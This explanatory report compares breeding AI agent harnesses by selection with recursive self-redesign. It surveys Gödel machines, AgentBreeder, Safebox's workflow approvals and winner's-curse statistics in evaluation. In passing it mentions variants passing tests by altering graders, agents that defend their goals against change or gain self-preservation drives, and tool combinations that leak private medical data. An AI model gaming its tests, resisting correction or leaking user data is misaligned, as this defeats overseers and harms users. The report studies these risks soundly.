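# Improving AI agents by selection across generations instead of self-redesign

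## What is the difference between selecting AI agents and letting an AI redesign itself?

Developers can improve AI agents by selection, as farmers improve wheat or cattle. They build many versions, test them, keep the best and make the next versions from those. No version alters itself. In self-redesign, the changes come from the AI system itself, which alters its own code, weights or configuration, or writes its own successor. Both methods can produce a series of agents with rising scores, so an observer can't tell from the scores alone which method was used.

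An AI agent consists of a language model and the software that operates it. The model by itself only continues a text. The software gives it instructions, runs the commands it produces, feeds back the results and determines when the job is finished. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) calls this software the *harness*, while *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and others call it the *scaffold*. The model and harness together form the agent's *configuration*, which is everything that defines the agent while it runs: the model, prompts, tools, memory rules and control code.

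### Three coding agents

In a hypothetical example, a developer who wants an agent that fixes software bugs builds three candidates, A, B and C, around the same model. The developer never changes the model's weights (the numbers set by training), so it is a *frozen model*. The agents differ only in their harness. Agent A has a short prompt and a file editor. Agent B has the same editor, a tool for running tests, and a prompt that forbids stopping before the tests pass. Agent C has A's prompt and editor plus a tool for searching the code.

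The developer gives each agent the same 20 bug reports, and a test suite checks the repairs. A repairs 8 bugs, B 12 and C 9. The test suite is the *evaluator*, though a person or another program could do the same job. The developer has decided beforehand that the best agent gets two offspring, the runner-up one and the last none. *Fitness* is the measure that decides how many offspring a variant gets, in this case the number of bugs repaired. The *proposer* is whoever or whatever writes the offspring, which might be the developer working by hand or a script that swaps tools at random. One round of proposing, scoring and keeping is a *generation*. An agent and all its descendants form a *lineage*, and A's lineage ends here because A gets no offspring.

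Selection can work among agents that share a model because their harnesses differ enough to change how they perform. Shah and Kathrotia report that when the same model runs in different production harnesses, its most common failures (quitting before testing, repeating a failed command, overflowing its context window) vary with the design of the harness, and the amount of text processed per solved task can vary tenfold.

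Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, write one round of improvement as three functions applied in sequence:

Aₜ₊₁ = R(Aₜ, F(P(Aₜ)))

Aₜ is the configuration in round t. The function P produces a candidate from it, F attaches feedback to the candidate, and R determines what goes into the next round. In the bug-repair case, P is the proposer, F is the test suite, and R is the developer's rule about offspring, except that R there handles three agents at once. This notation lets us make a vague question about self-improvement precise by asking whether P stays the same from round to round or changes along with A.

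### Machines that design better machines

*Recursive self-improvement* is improvement in which each gain also makes the system better at producing the next one. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) considered a machine that surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, he argued, this machine would design better machines than people can. Its successors would do better still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

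The argument doesn't require a program that edits itself. Good (1962) had already distinguished self-improvement from designing a successor. He wrote that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, but that people could get round this by permitting it to improve itself, for example by growing larger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise interprets Good's idea as a feedback process in technology as a whole, which AI agents, human researchers and automated tests could carry on together.

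Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes an AI that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is worthwhile. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that systematically searches for proofs about possible rewrites. To be accepted, a rewrite must be proven to bring more expected future reward if made now than leaving the code as it is. The machine then carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher. Since leaving the code as it is includes continuing the search, the proof also shows that making the rewrite now is better than waiting for another one. Schmidhuber therefore calls the change globally optimal, relative to the axioms and resources the machine starts with.

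Requiring a proof severely limits the machine. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, so the machine must reject some improvements that would help. With limited time and memory, it must also forgo every improvement whose proof is too long to find. Selection requires much weaker evidence. The developer in the example has no proof that running tests makes agents better, and perhaps no theory of why it would, but can select on the result of 12 repaired bugs against 8.

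### Three questions and a four-step scale

Most systems that researchers build fall between the three bug-repairing agents and the Gödel machine. Where a system falls depends on what may change, who writes the variants, and who decides which survive. Shah and Kathrotia compare systems on nearly the same points: who proposes an edit, which code the edit may change, and where the evaluator is located.

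A program can redesign itself only in part, writing its own variants while a person decides which survive. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, generated and modified its own problem-solving rules. Ren, Chen and colleagues, following an early criticism by Schmidhuber, note that its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and pruned the unproductive rules by hand.

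Sorted by these questions, the systems form a scale of four steps.

| Step | What may change | Who writes the variants | Who decides which survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Settings, prompts or tools within a fixed design | A random operator or a person | Outside tests or people |
| 2 | The harness, often all of its code | A fixed language model that is not itself under selection | Outside tests and a fixed rule for keeping variants |
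| 3 | The harness, including the parts the agent uses when it edits code | The selected agent | Outside tests and a fixed rule for keeping variants |
| 4 | The harness and the procedure that improves it | The agent, through an improver that is open to edits as well | Usually outside tests, though edits may reach the rules for keeping variants |

FOA, a method described in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is a pure case of step 1. It adapts a frozen model to new data by varying a small set of prompts, which here are strings of numbers rather than sentences. In each round it draws a population of candidates from the distribution m + τ·N(0, Σ), a bell-shaped cloud with centre m, width τ and shape Σ. It scores and ranks the candidates on the incoming data, then moves and reshapes the cloud to favour the successful ones. The model's weights,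 the scoring function and the rule for moving the cloud stay fixed.

FOA tunes a model, but the same kind of blind variation also works on agents. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) used a genetic algorithm, a standard method of random variation and selection, to evolve controllers for teams of attacking and defending agents, and compared it with a variant that includes a language model. People can also take the place of the random operator in the same step. Engineers built SWE-agent, an early harness for repairing software, by reading failed runs and rewriting the prompts and tools themselves.

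In step 2, a language model does the writing. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes a system of the same name in which language models rewrite programs and the better programs survive. In one experiment, the programs were harnesses for competition mathematics. The search ran for 75 generations with a small frozen model, gpt-4.1-nano. Each candidate harness attempted the same 30 problems three times, with at most ten calls to the model per problem. The resulting harness gives the model several expert roles, puts the answers through a round of peer review, and then merges them. Nobody designed that arrangement, but the harness also had no part in the search that found it, because it was built to solve mathematics problems, not to write harnesses.

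A coding agent can modify itself, which makes step 3 possible. In Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the agent under selection edits its own Python code, and benchmark results replace Schmidhuber's proofs. The underlying model and the rules of the search stay fixed. Hyperagents, a later system on step 4, can also modify the component that proposes the changes.

Real systems do not always fit a single step. Zhou and colleagues class the Darwin Gödel Machine's updates as joint work, because a diagnosis of what went wrong guides the agent's attempt to modify itself. The last column of the table can vary too. Shah and Kathrotia want grading scripts and logs kept in read-only storage outside the agent's reach, so no variant can pass a test by altering it. But *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) mentions a system, RQGM, whose evaluation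 criteria evolve during the search.

### Where selection ends

The biggest difference on the scale is between steps 2 and 3. Niu and colleagues provide a test for it when they write that the defining question of recursive self-improvement is "whether a retained modification changes how the next improvement is produced". In the example, agent B's retained modification is the habit of running tests before it stops. If the developer writes B's offspring, this habit makes B better at repairing bugs but doesn't change how the next variant is produced. If B writes its own offspring, it will run tests on those too, so the same line in its prompt affects both how it repairs bugs and how it produces the next variant.

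Niu and colleagues therefore treat systems with a fixed outer loop as precursors of recursive self-improvement. In this report, "selection only" means steps 1 and 2.

The test needs care because earlier results always influence later proposals in some way. In FOA, successful candidates move the cloud from which the next ones come. In Meta-Harness, a step 2 system, an outside coding model rewrites harnesses and can search the code, scores and run records of earlier attempts. But in both systems, only the input to the proposer P changes. P remains the same function, because FOA's rule for moving the cloud and Meta-Harness's coding model stay the same from the first round to the last.

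Suppose a developer breeds a good coding agent on step 2 and then uses it as the proposer for the next campaign. No agent has edited its own files, and P stayed fixed within each campaign. Across campaigns, however, a retained improvement changes how the next one is produced, so the developer's decision has made the process recursive. This is the feedback Good described. Whether a development programme counts as selection alone therefore depends on the period considered, and a developer who wants to stay on step 2 has to avoid using the winning agents as proposers.

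A positive result on the test does not mean that improvement speeds up. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) borrows a distinction from Duan and colleagues. Recursion is *structural* when an inherited revision controls a later round of improvement, and *effective* only when it also yields better successors for a comparable budget under independent assessment. The test detects only structural recursion, so an agent that passes may write its own successors for a hundred generations without getting better at writing them.

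All four steps are compatible with a frozen model, so unchanged weights do not show that a system uses only selection. They also do not show that progress will soon level off. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) points out that a better tool or a better way of splitting up a task can let the same weights produce repairs that the previous configuration could never have proposed. In the paper's account, progress reaches a ceiling once changes to the harness stop expanding what the system can reach, and one has to check whether that has happened.

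The literature's labels are of little help here, since authors use "self-improving" and "self-evolving" for systems on every step. Rosser and Foerster (2025), in *AgentBreeder*, apply "self-improvement" to an evolutionary search over harnesses. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, decline to set a strict threshold and cover everything from "proto-evolution", such as prompting with feedback, to fully autonomous reconfiguration. Zhou and colleagues use "recursive self-improvement" to cover methods in which a separate "teacher" makes the changes. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) uses the same term for a process in which a fixed author revises a package of robot skills, but states that "The recursion is over the artifact, not over the author". A few works are stricter. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) uses "self-evolution" when a system generates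 changes from experience and retains them, and reserves "recursive self-improvement" for cases where the improver itself is revised.

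## Who proposes selection in place of self-redesign, and what do they claim for it?

Alan Turing proposed something close to breeding machines in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), to save labour rather than for safety. He wanted a machine that could pass for a person in a written conversation. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, he estimated that about sixty people would need fifty years to program one by hand, even if they discarded none of their work, so he thought a faster method was desirable.

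Turing's alternative was to program the mind of a child and then educate it. Nobody could expect a good child machine at the first attempt, so the experimenter would build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. In Turing's comparison with evolution, the structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. A person both proposes the changes and evaluates them, which puts the scheme nearest to step 1 of the scale.

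Turing hoped that this would go faster than evolution. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed it up. The experimenter also doesn't have to wait for random mutations, since someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would cure it. (AIs might one day do this directing themselves, a case that Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models.)

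Turing asked how the child machine can change as it learns when its rules are supposed to describe everything it will ever do. He answered that learning alters only minor rules with an "ephemeral validity", while the rules of operation stay the same. A modern agent works the same way when it adds notes to its memory under fixed rules, which only the experimenter changes.

Turing did not claim that selection gives more control. He expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. The same is true of any machine chosen by its results, because the experimenter can't tell from a good result what produced it.

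### Faster AI research without a self-modifying agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that AI can speed up AI development without any agent modifying itself. For example, one system could suggest designs, a second could train them, and a third could score the results, while people decide what to build next.

In a later post, Drexler calls this kind of division of labour an "open-agency architecture" and defines it by its roles rather than by the systems that fill them. In principle, large and arbitrarily capable models could fill every role. The safety gain is supposed to come from the structure. An agent that pursues a goal may defend it against change, whereas a planning model takes its goal from a prompt that people can replace. An agent may also keep its plans hidden inside it, while an agency writes them out where people can read them.

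Drexler argues for separating roles, and selection is only one way to do that. His argument removes the self-modifying agent but leaves Good's feedback in place, because the design system may help to build a better design system. Showing that acceleration would be slower or gentler would take a separate argument.

*Tools want to become agents*, a post on the same family of proposals, raises a different difficulty. If people ask an AI for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources they control, the AI is itself one of those resources, and an unusually effective one, so the best plan may well be to let it act as an agent and improve itself. The argument doesn't require the tool to have desires, only that it consider such plans and that they rate highly. The same could happen under selection. A fixed language model that writes harnesses might write one that edits its own code, and an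 evaluator that uses only scores would keep it if it scored well. A developer who wants to stay on step 2 therefore needs a rule that rejects such variants whatever their score.

### Safebox and "continuous directed evolution"

The most explicit current proposal is Safebots' *Directed Evolution*, which promotes the vendor's own platform, Safebox, as a safer alternative to recursive self-improvement. Safebots calls the method "continuous directed evolution", a term it borrows from the laboratory technique for improving enzymes.

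Safebots describes a system in which the language model never changes. People approve each tool once, by a vote that requires a set number of approvers to sign. The system may then combine approved tools into workflows. Each workflow is a declared graph of steps, and each tool has a signed manifest that lists its inputs, outputs, network access and kind of effect. A program checks every new workflow before it runs. People also decide what counts as useful. The company says the system gains new combinations of powers that people have already approved, but no new basic powers.

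*Context* (Magarshak, 2026) describes part of the same software more formally. A language model writes small programs, people review them before they become active, and the system then selects among them by fitness, defined only as a number between 0 and 1. Each program runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it reads a fixed copy of its input and can propose changes but not make them. It has 50 milliseconds, 64 megabytes of memory and no network access except through named channels.

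These limits may matter more than the list of approved tools. If the approvers accept one tool that runs arbitrary code, the "combinations" include every program the sandbox can run, so the sandbox alone determines what the system can do.

On the four-step scale, Safebox as described belongs on step 2, with a fixed model as proposer and people and programs as evaluators. Fixing the model is not enough to keep it there, because the process becomes structurally recursive if an approved tool helps write or choose later tools. Safebots lists a component called Code, which generates code and runs experiments. To prevent recursion, Safebots would need a rule about what tools may be used to build.

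The company's marketing is also hard to reconcile with approving a tool only once. *How and why Safebots will replace AI Agents*, a pitch from Qbix, the firm behind the underlying platform, describes AI that writes custom tools on demand and tools that adapt when a website changes its interface. An adapted tool is new code, so either the approvers sign each new version, and the library grows no faster than they can review it, or the system runs code that nobody approved. Safebots' design principles include an audit of every tool and workflow before execution, which suggests the first. The company also describes its agent layer as a developer preview and lists governance among the parts of Safebox still under development.

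### Ninety-nine percent of what?

Safebots claims that its method achieves roughly 99 percent of what recursive self-improvement promises. It supports this with a different claim, that its workflows cover about 99 percent of what open-ended agents do, because most useful work recombines patterns that someone has already worked out. The company's summary of its essay on this point, in the Safebots profile, describes the remaining one percent as actions with unsupervised side effects, which it believes should not exist at all. The summary includes no benchmark, list of tasks or count, and nothing in it suggests that anyone measured the one percent.

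Even a careful survey of what agents do today would not support the larger claim. It could show that approved tools cover nearly all current tasks, but recursive self-improvement is meant to produce abilities that today's agents lack, which the survey would not measure.

The number of possible tool combinations is a better argument for the company. With 36 approved tools, there are 1,296 two-step sequences and more than 60 million five-step ones, even without branching. Some of these are surely useful workflows that nobody has thought of, but we can't tell from the number of sequences how many are useful or whether any would solve a given problem. ShinkaEvolve's search did find a mathematics harness that nobody had designed, but its language models could write new code. The company's model is also fixed, so if it can't identify which tools a hard problem needs, giving it more tools won't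 help.

A fair test would give a Safebox library and a self-modifying agent the same starting model, the same budget and a set of tasks chosen in advance. The 99 percent claim remains unproven until someone runs such a test.

### Two harmless tools that leak data together

The safety claim is easier to examine, because a small example is enough. Suppose the approvers consider two tools. The first reads a user's calendar and passes the entries to the next step of a workflow. The second sends a given text to a given email address. A leak requires both access to private data and a way to send it out. Each tool has only one of these, so neither can leak anything by itself, and the approvers can pass both in good faith. But a workflow that feeds the first into the second has both, and it can email the title of a medical appointment to the user's colleagues even though each tool does only what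 it was approved to do.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe nearly this case in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. A calendar assistant can list events, update them and send email. When a user enters a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting, the assistant moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, revealing what the appointment is for. No attacker is involved, and no tool malfunctions. Doshi and colleagues connect this with an old observation from software engineering that complex systems often fail because features that are safe separately conflict when they run together.

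Magarshak's theorem about combinations concerns a different property, correctness, which means that every valid input to a program gives an output in the declared format. A chain of programs is correct if each program is correct and its output fits the input format of the next, which Magarshak proves by induction on the chain's length. The calendar tool outputs text and the email tool accepts text, so their chain satisfies the theorem even though it leaks the appointment.

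So approving each part does not make a combination safe. But Safebots also promises to check every workflow before it runs, and work by Doshi and colleagues suggests that such a check could catch the leak, given the right information. They label data as private or public, label tools by whether they can write to the outside, and forbid private data to flow into tools that can. They tested these rules on a formal model of the system, using a program that tries every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, the program soon found sequences that leaked private data by email. With the rules, it found none, and the assistant could still reschedule a meeting and notify the people involved.

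The result is preliminary. It concerns a model of the software and sequences of limited length, and it holds only if the labels are right. With the four items in a Safebox manifest, a checker could detect that calendar data flows into an email, but it couldn't determine whether this particular title is private unless the declared data types include that information. The checker could block every flow from calendar to email, which would make the assistant much less useful, or it could ask a person each time. Doshi and colleagues warn that people who get too many such requests stop reading them.

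Labels also miss some leaks. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) studies agents with ordinary tools and no attacker, in cases where no single tool result reveals the sensitive fact but several together do. A record of someone's weekly bus trips and a list of clinic opening hours might each count as harmless, but an agent that combines them can guess that the person is having a course of treatment. A rule that labels information private when it comes from private sources would miss this leak, because neither source was private.

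Safebots can reasonably make the narrower claim that a restricted workflow language makes it possible to rule out dangers someone has written down in advance. The restrictions and checks provide this protection, and they would work equally well if people wrote every workflow by hand instead of evolving it.

### Warnings about evolution, and Clune's reasons for going ahead

Others see evolution as the danger. Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection will give AI systems drives to preserve themselves, dominate and gather resources. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more.

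Others favor selection because it might be faster. A reader commenting on an article by the research group Forethought suggests that a population of competing and recombining models could grow faster, and level off later, than a single system that works on itself. The models that make better improvements would get more computing time. The models would still redesign their successors, so this proposal adds selection to self-redesign and offers none of the restraint that Safebots advertises.

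Jeff Clune has co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that aims to build self-improving AI. He is known for work on open-ended algorithms, which keep producing new and varied results instead of closing in on one goal. An interview about the company, *AI that improves itself indefinitely*, describes its approach as using open-endedness to reach recursive self-improvement, which "no one has yet achieved". In this approach, evolutionary methods are a route to self-redesign.

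Clune, in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, says he has lost sleep over this work. He has co-authored papers warning that open-ended algorithms carry risks of their own, because they are creative and can surprise the people who run them. He gives three reasons for going ahead. First, superintelligent AI could cure diseases, create abundance and relieve the pressure on nature, and he thinks these benefits outweigh the risks. Second, he thinks someone will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should take part. Third, he believes open-ended methods can make AI safer, and he cites his earlier work with colleagues on programs that automatically search for surprising abilities and failures in leading models.

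In his first reason, Clune compares self-improving AI with going without superintelligence, but someone choosing between the two methods needs a comparison with reaching the same cures more slowly by selection. His second reason depends on a prediction for which he gives no evidence, and he doesn't discuss whether another well-staffed company would bring the event forward. His third reason is the most concrete, and people who reject self-redesign could accept it too, because developers can use a search program to look for a model's failures while both the program and the model stay fixed.

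## How does one generation of selection work?

A generation starts with a group of scored agents and ends with a slightly different group. The search program picks parents, a proposer writes variants of them, and an evaluator scores the variants by running them on tasks. The program then keeps or discards each variant and updates the archive, a store of earlier variants that it can use as new parents. According to *EvoMaestro* (2026), all existing systems that evolve programs with a language model share this basic loop.

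### AgentBreeder, stage by stage

AgentBreeder, Rosser and Foerster's search over harnesses, is a useful example because it contains every stage. Each harness is a Python program that runs several copies of one model, gives each copy a role and passes messages between them. The search starts from seven hand-designed harnesses. One has the model reason step by step, another has copies of it debate, and another assigns each question to an expert role.

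```
archive = seven hand-designed harnesses, run and scored on every goal

for each generation:
    group the archive into clusters of similar designs
    elites = the Pareto front of each cluster

    for each new variant:
        two times in three: pick one elite; the language model mutates it
        otherwise:          pick two elites; the language model combines them
        the language model reviews and revises the new code twice
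        if the code crashes: the model sees the error and repairs it
                             (at most three attempts)
        run the variant on the validation tasks and score it on every goal
        add the variant and its scores to the archive

test the best harnesses on tasks that the search never used
```

The *elites* are the harnesses that may have offspring. To find them, AgentBreeder sorts the archive into clusters of similar designs and lets harnesses compete only within their own cluster. A debate harness, for example, only has to beat other debate harnesses. The developer controls how strict the selection is by setting how similar two designs must be to share a cluster. If every harness has its own cluster, all of them are elites and there is no selection. With a single cluster, a new kind of design has to match the best established ones immediately to become an elite.

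The elites in a cluster form its *Pareto front*. A harness is on the front if no other harness in the cluster scores at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. AgentBreeder's two goals are usually performance on a task benchmark and safety on a set of harmful requests, though Rosser and Foerster also reversed the safety score to search for unsafe harnesses.

AgentBreeder keeps every variant in its archive, so a weak one can become a parent later if the clusters change and it lands in one where no other variant beats it. One set of runs produced 10 variants per generation for 20 generations, so its archives could grow to 207 harnesses.

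AgentBreeder changes only the harnesses from one generation to the next. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes them, and a frozen GPT-4o mini runs inside them. The prompts, tests and selection rule stay the same throughout. This puts AgentBreeder on step 2 of the scale.

Most of the money goes into testing. Three runs of 20 generations, including the final evaluation, cost Rosser and Foerster about $600. About $500 of this paid for GPT-4o mini, which attempts the tasks, and $100 for Claude, which writes the harnesses. A developer can therefore save money by testing each variant on fewer tasks, but this makes the scores less reliable.

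### Choosing the parents

An experiment in *DeltaEvolve* (2026) suggests that the choice of parents matters a lot. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs, shows its language model the best earlier programs with their scores. When the experiment replaced these with randomly chosen programs, performance collapsed, even though the model could still see every score.

The same test results can lead to different parents under different rules. In the earlier bug-repair example, agents A, B and C repaired 8, 12 and 9 of 20 bugs. Suppose also that a repair costs $1 with A, $2 with B and $3 with C. The table gives each agent's chance of becoming the next parent.

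| Rule | A | B | C | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best | 0% | 100% | 0% | All later variants descend from one agent |
| Truncation: the top two breed equally | 0% | 50% | 50% | One bug more or less at the cut-off can end a lineage |
| Tournament: draw two at random, and the better one breeds | 0% | 67% | 33% | The size of a lead makes no difference |
| Score-proportional choice | 28% | 41% | 31% | The best agent has little advantage when scores are close |
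| Pareto selection on repairs and price | 50% | 50% | 0% | With more goals, fewer agents drop out |

Keeping only the best agent is simple and uses the whole budget on the most promising one. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes a round that works this way. The current harness attempts 48 tasks four times each. An outside model, Kimi K3, reads the results and writes two new versions, which attempt the same tasks. The program rejects a version if its average score falls by more than two points, or if certain faults, such as repeated calls or missing answers, become five points more common. It keeps the better of the versions that pass. Allowing a small drop in score lets in changes that help in ways the average doesn't capture, but it also lets in slightly worse harnesses, and several small losses could add up. Because the search follows a single lineage, it also can't return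 to a rejected design that might have led to better ones.

*GRAFT* (Ebrahimi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) combines tournaments with truncation. The search keeps a population of five harnesses and picks a parent by drawing three at random and taking the best. The top harness wins whenever it is drawn, which is 60 percent of the time. The second wins 30 percent of the time and the third 10 percent. The bottom two can't win, because any draw of three includes a better harness. After scoring two offspring, the program keeps the best five of the seven. A larger draw would favour the top harnesses more, so the developer can adjust the selection pressure by changing the draw size.

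Choosing parents in proportion to their scores works badly once all the agents are good. If three agents solve 90, 91 and 92 percent of the tasks, each has close to a one-in-three chance of breeding, so selection barely favours the best. *BiFE* (2026), which evolves decision rules for mathematical optimisation software, avoids this by using ranks. In a population of N, the candidate of rank r is chosen with probability proportional to 1/(r + N). With 20 candidates, the first is about 1.9 times as likely to breed as the last, however small the gap between their scores. BiFE also reduces testing by giving every candidate a quick test and running only the top fraction on real problems.

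Boltzmann selection, which *DarwinTOD* (2026) uses to evolve strategies for dialogue systems, makes a strategy's chance of becoming a parent proportional to e^(score/T). At a low "temperature" T, the best strategy is nearly always chosen, and at a high one the choice is almost random. The developer can make selection as strong as they like by lowering T, but has to find a suitable value.

With Pareto selection, the developer doesn't have to decide in advance how many dollars a repaired bug is worth. This advantage shrinks as the developer adds goals. An agent stays on the Pareto front if it is unbeaten on just one goal or combination of goals, so with enough goals nearly every agent is an elite. Someone still has to choose one agent from the front to deploy.

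Archives address a different problem, the loss of designs that are weak now but could lead to something better. Rosser and Foerster describe AgentBreeder as ADAS, an earlier search, with several goals and "quality-diversity" added. A quality-diversity search looks for the best agent of each kind instead of the best overall. The drawback is that each generation uses part of its test budget on variants of weaker designs, many of which will never lead to a better agent. The developer must also define what counts as a different kind of agent, and with a poor definition the archive could keep many versions of the same idea. An agent's own score doesn't reliably predict how good its offspring will be, so some systems choose parents by the scores of their descendants.

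### Random changes and informed ones

Earlier evolutionary systems usually made changes blindly. *Digital Ecosystems* (2009) evolved sequences of software agents to answer users' requests. Its mutations inserted, replaced or deleted an agent at a random place in a sequence, without any information about why the sequence had done badly. This can work when most combinations of parts at least run, but a random change to a Python program usually breaks it.

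A language model can read the program and write a change for a reason. AgentBreeder keeps some randomness by drawing from a list of prepared instructions, such as adding a moderator to a debate or turning a supporter into a sceptic, which the model then implements in code. *EvoMAS* (2026) limits each mutation to one type of component, such as the prompts or the tools, which makes it easier to tell what caused a change in the score. *CliffSearch* (2026) has one operator for finding new ideas and another for repairing incorrect or weak variants. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) sorts model-written edits into nine categories, including adjusting a numerical setting, fixing a bug, removing code and changing the program's whole architecture.

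How well a model can direct its changes depends on what it reads. AgentBreeder's prompts include the parents' code, the scores of earlier harnesses and any error message from a crash, but no record of a task that ran normally and ended in a wrong answer. GRAFT adds such records, showing the model up to three successful and six failed runs for each parent, but not the correct answers.

Ebrahimi and colleagues ran the search with and without these records, keeping the starting harnesses, selection rules and budget the same. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in 11 languages, the final harness solved 56.7 percent of the test problems without the records and 91.6 percent with them. On ARC, a set of abstract puzzles with coloured grids, the result rose only from 56.7 percent without the records to 58.0 percent with them.

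One of their runs on another benchmark, CRUXEval, shows how a log can help. The agent sees a Python function and an output and has to find an input that produces it. The hand-designed harnesses often found the right values but packed them into a single bundle, so the function stopped with an error about a missing argument. The best of these harnesses scored 43.8 percent, and the score alone didn't show the cause. But three to five of the six failed runs the model saw contained this error. In generation 5, the model added a step that reports how many arguments the function takes. In generation 6, it forbade bundled answers, and in generation 10, it wrote code to unpack them. These three harnesses scored 53.9, 59.4 and 68.8 percent on the validation tasks.

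The logs helped most where many failures had the same simple cause. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute much of the large gain on MGSM to simple fixes, such as converting answers to the format the evaluator expects, so the gain doesn't show that the agents became much better at mathematics. They also tested only one final harness per condition, so we don't know how much the results of a second search would differ. The 1.3-point gain on ARC is too small to distinguish from chance, because with 200 test puzzles each result has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

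Informed changes are often wrong, too. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite task instructions after seeing examples of failures. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites improved on the version they replaced, depending on the model and task. A proposer that reads logs therefore still needs an evaluator that can reject most of its changes.

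In these loops, the same model usually wrote and followed the instructions. In *TTHE* (2026), one frozen model solves the tasks, writes new harnesses and also judges which to keep. This resembles self-redesign, but a better harness doesn't make a better proposer, because only the solver runs inside the evolving harness. The proposers and the judge use a separate, fixed one. The more immediate concern is that the model, as judge, may miss the same mistakes it makes as solver.

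### Twenty equal variants

A search can also go wrong with an honest evaluator and a good selection rule, because test scores are partly luck. Suppose that 20 variants are equally good and each truly solves 50 percent of all tasks of a certain kind. The developer tests each variant on its own random sample of 50 tasks. A variant will solve 25 on average, but some will do better and some worse. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this chance variation, is

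√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.071, or about 7 percentage points.

The highest of 20 random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the middle, so

expected score of the best variant ≈ 50 + 1.87 × 7.1 ≈ 63 percent.

The developer sees a 13-point gain where there is none. This kind of bad luck is common. In 88 percent of such tests, at least one of the 20 variants will solve 30 or more of its 50 tasks.

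The error grows with the number of variants. With 200 variants, about as many as AgentBreeder can produce in 20 generations, the best would have an expected score of 69 percent. The error shrinks slowly as the number of tasks increases. Running the 20 variants on 200 tasks each requires four times as much testing, and the best one still has an expected score of 57 percent.

Statisticians call this error the *winner's curse*. In a real search the variants do differ, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang give a formula for the part that is luck. When the variants' errors are independent, it reduces to

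overstatement = (1 − h²) × κ × √(s² + e²), where h² = s² / (s² + e²).

Here s is the spread of the variants' true abilities, e is the standard error of the test, and κ depends only on the number of variants (1.03 for 4, 1.77 for 16 and 1.87 for 20). h² is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in ability. If the true abilities in the example had a spread of 5 points, h² would be about one third. The best-scoring of the 20 variants would then lead the average by about 16 points on the test, but only 5 of those points would be real. If s is zero, the formula gives the earlier 13-point lead, which is due entirely to luck.

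*Feedback Over Form* (2026) found this effect in an evolutionary search over pipelines of small coding models. The search scored each pipeline once, on 25 problems, so a single lucky answer added 4 points. When the experimenters reran the main configurations and averaged five runs, the scores dropped by 5 to 7 percent. The search had selected "lucky genomes", and the pipeline that scored highest on retesting came from a run that hadn't reached the highest score during the search.

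The problem can get worse when a search uses the same tasks in every generation, as most do. Hu and Tang ran their loops for 20 generations and scored the final instructions on 600 tasks the search had never used. Loops that selected on 16 tasks overstated their final accuracy by 13 to 20 points, and loops that selected on 256 tasks overstated it by 1 to 5 points. They also tested GEPA, a widely used program for evolving prompts. When GEPA started from an already good prompt and selected on 16 tasks, it reported gains of 25 points on each of two benchmarks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

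### Retesting and held-out tasks

The developer with 20 equal variants can correct the score by testing the winner on 50 new tasks. Its expected score on these is 50 percent, because the luck that made it win was specific to the old tasks. The developer should use only the new score, since averaging it with the old one would give about 57 percent, which is still inflated. The new score has a standard error of 7 points, so it could easily fall anywhere between 36 and 64 percent. With 500 new tasks, this range shrinks to roughly 46 to 54 percent.

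Rerunning the old tasks corrects less of the winner's luck than running new ones. Repeated runs average out the luck of a model that happens to answer correctly once, so *Feedback Over Form* recommends three to five runs per variant. But the winner may also have been lucky in which tasks the developer drew. If a variant reliably solves 32 of the 50 tasks but only half of other tasks, ten more runs on the same 50 will give 64 percent each time, and only different tasks can reveal the lower rate. Developers therefore set aside *held-out tasks*, which the search never uses for selection.

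Neither remedy works when the evaluator is consistently wrong. *DarwinTOD* averages many critiques from language models, but according to its own analysis, the average approaches the true quality plus any systematic bias. If the models are biased towards long answers, averaging more critiques will make the scores favour long answers more reliably.

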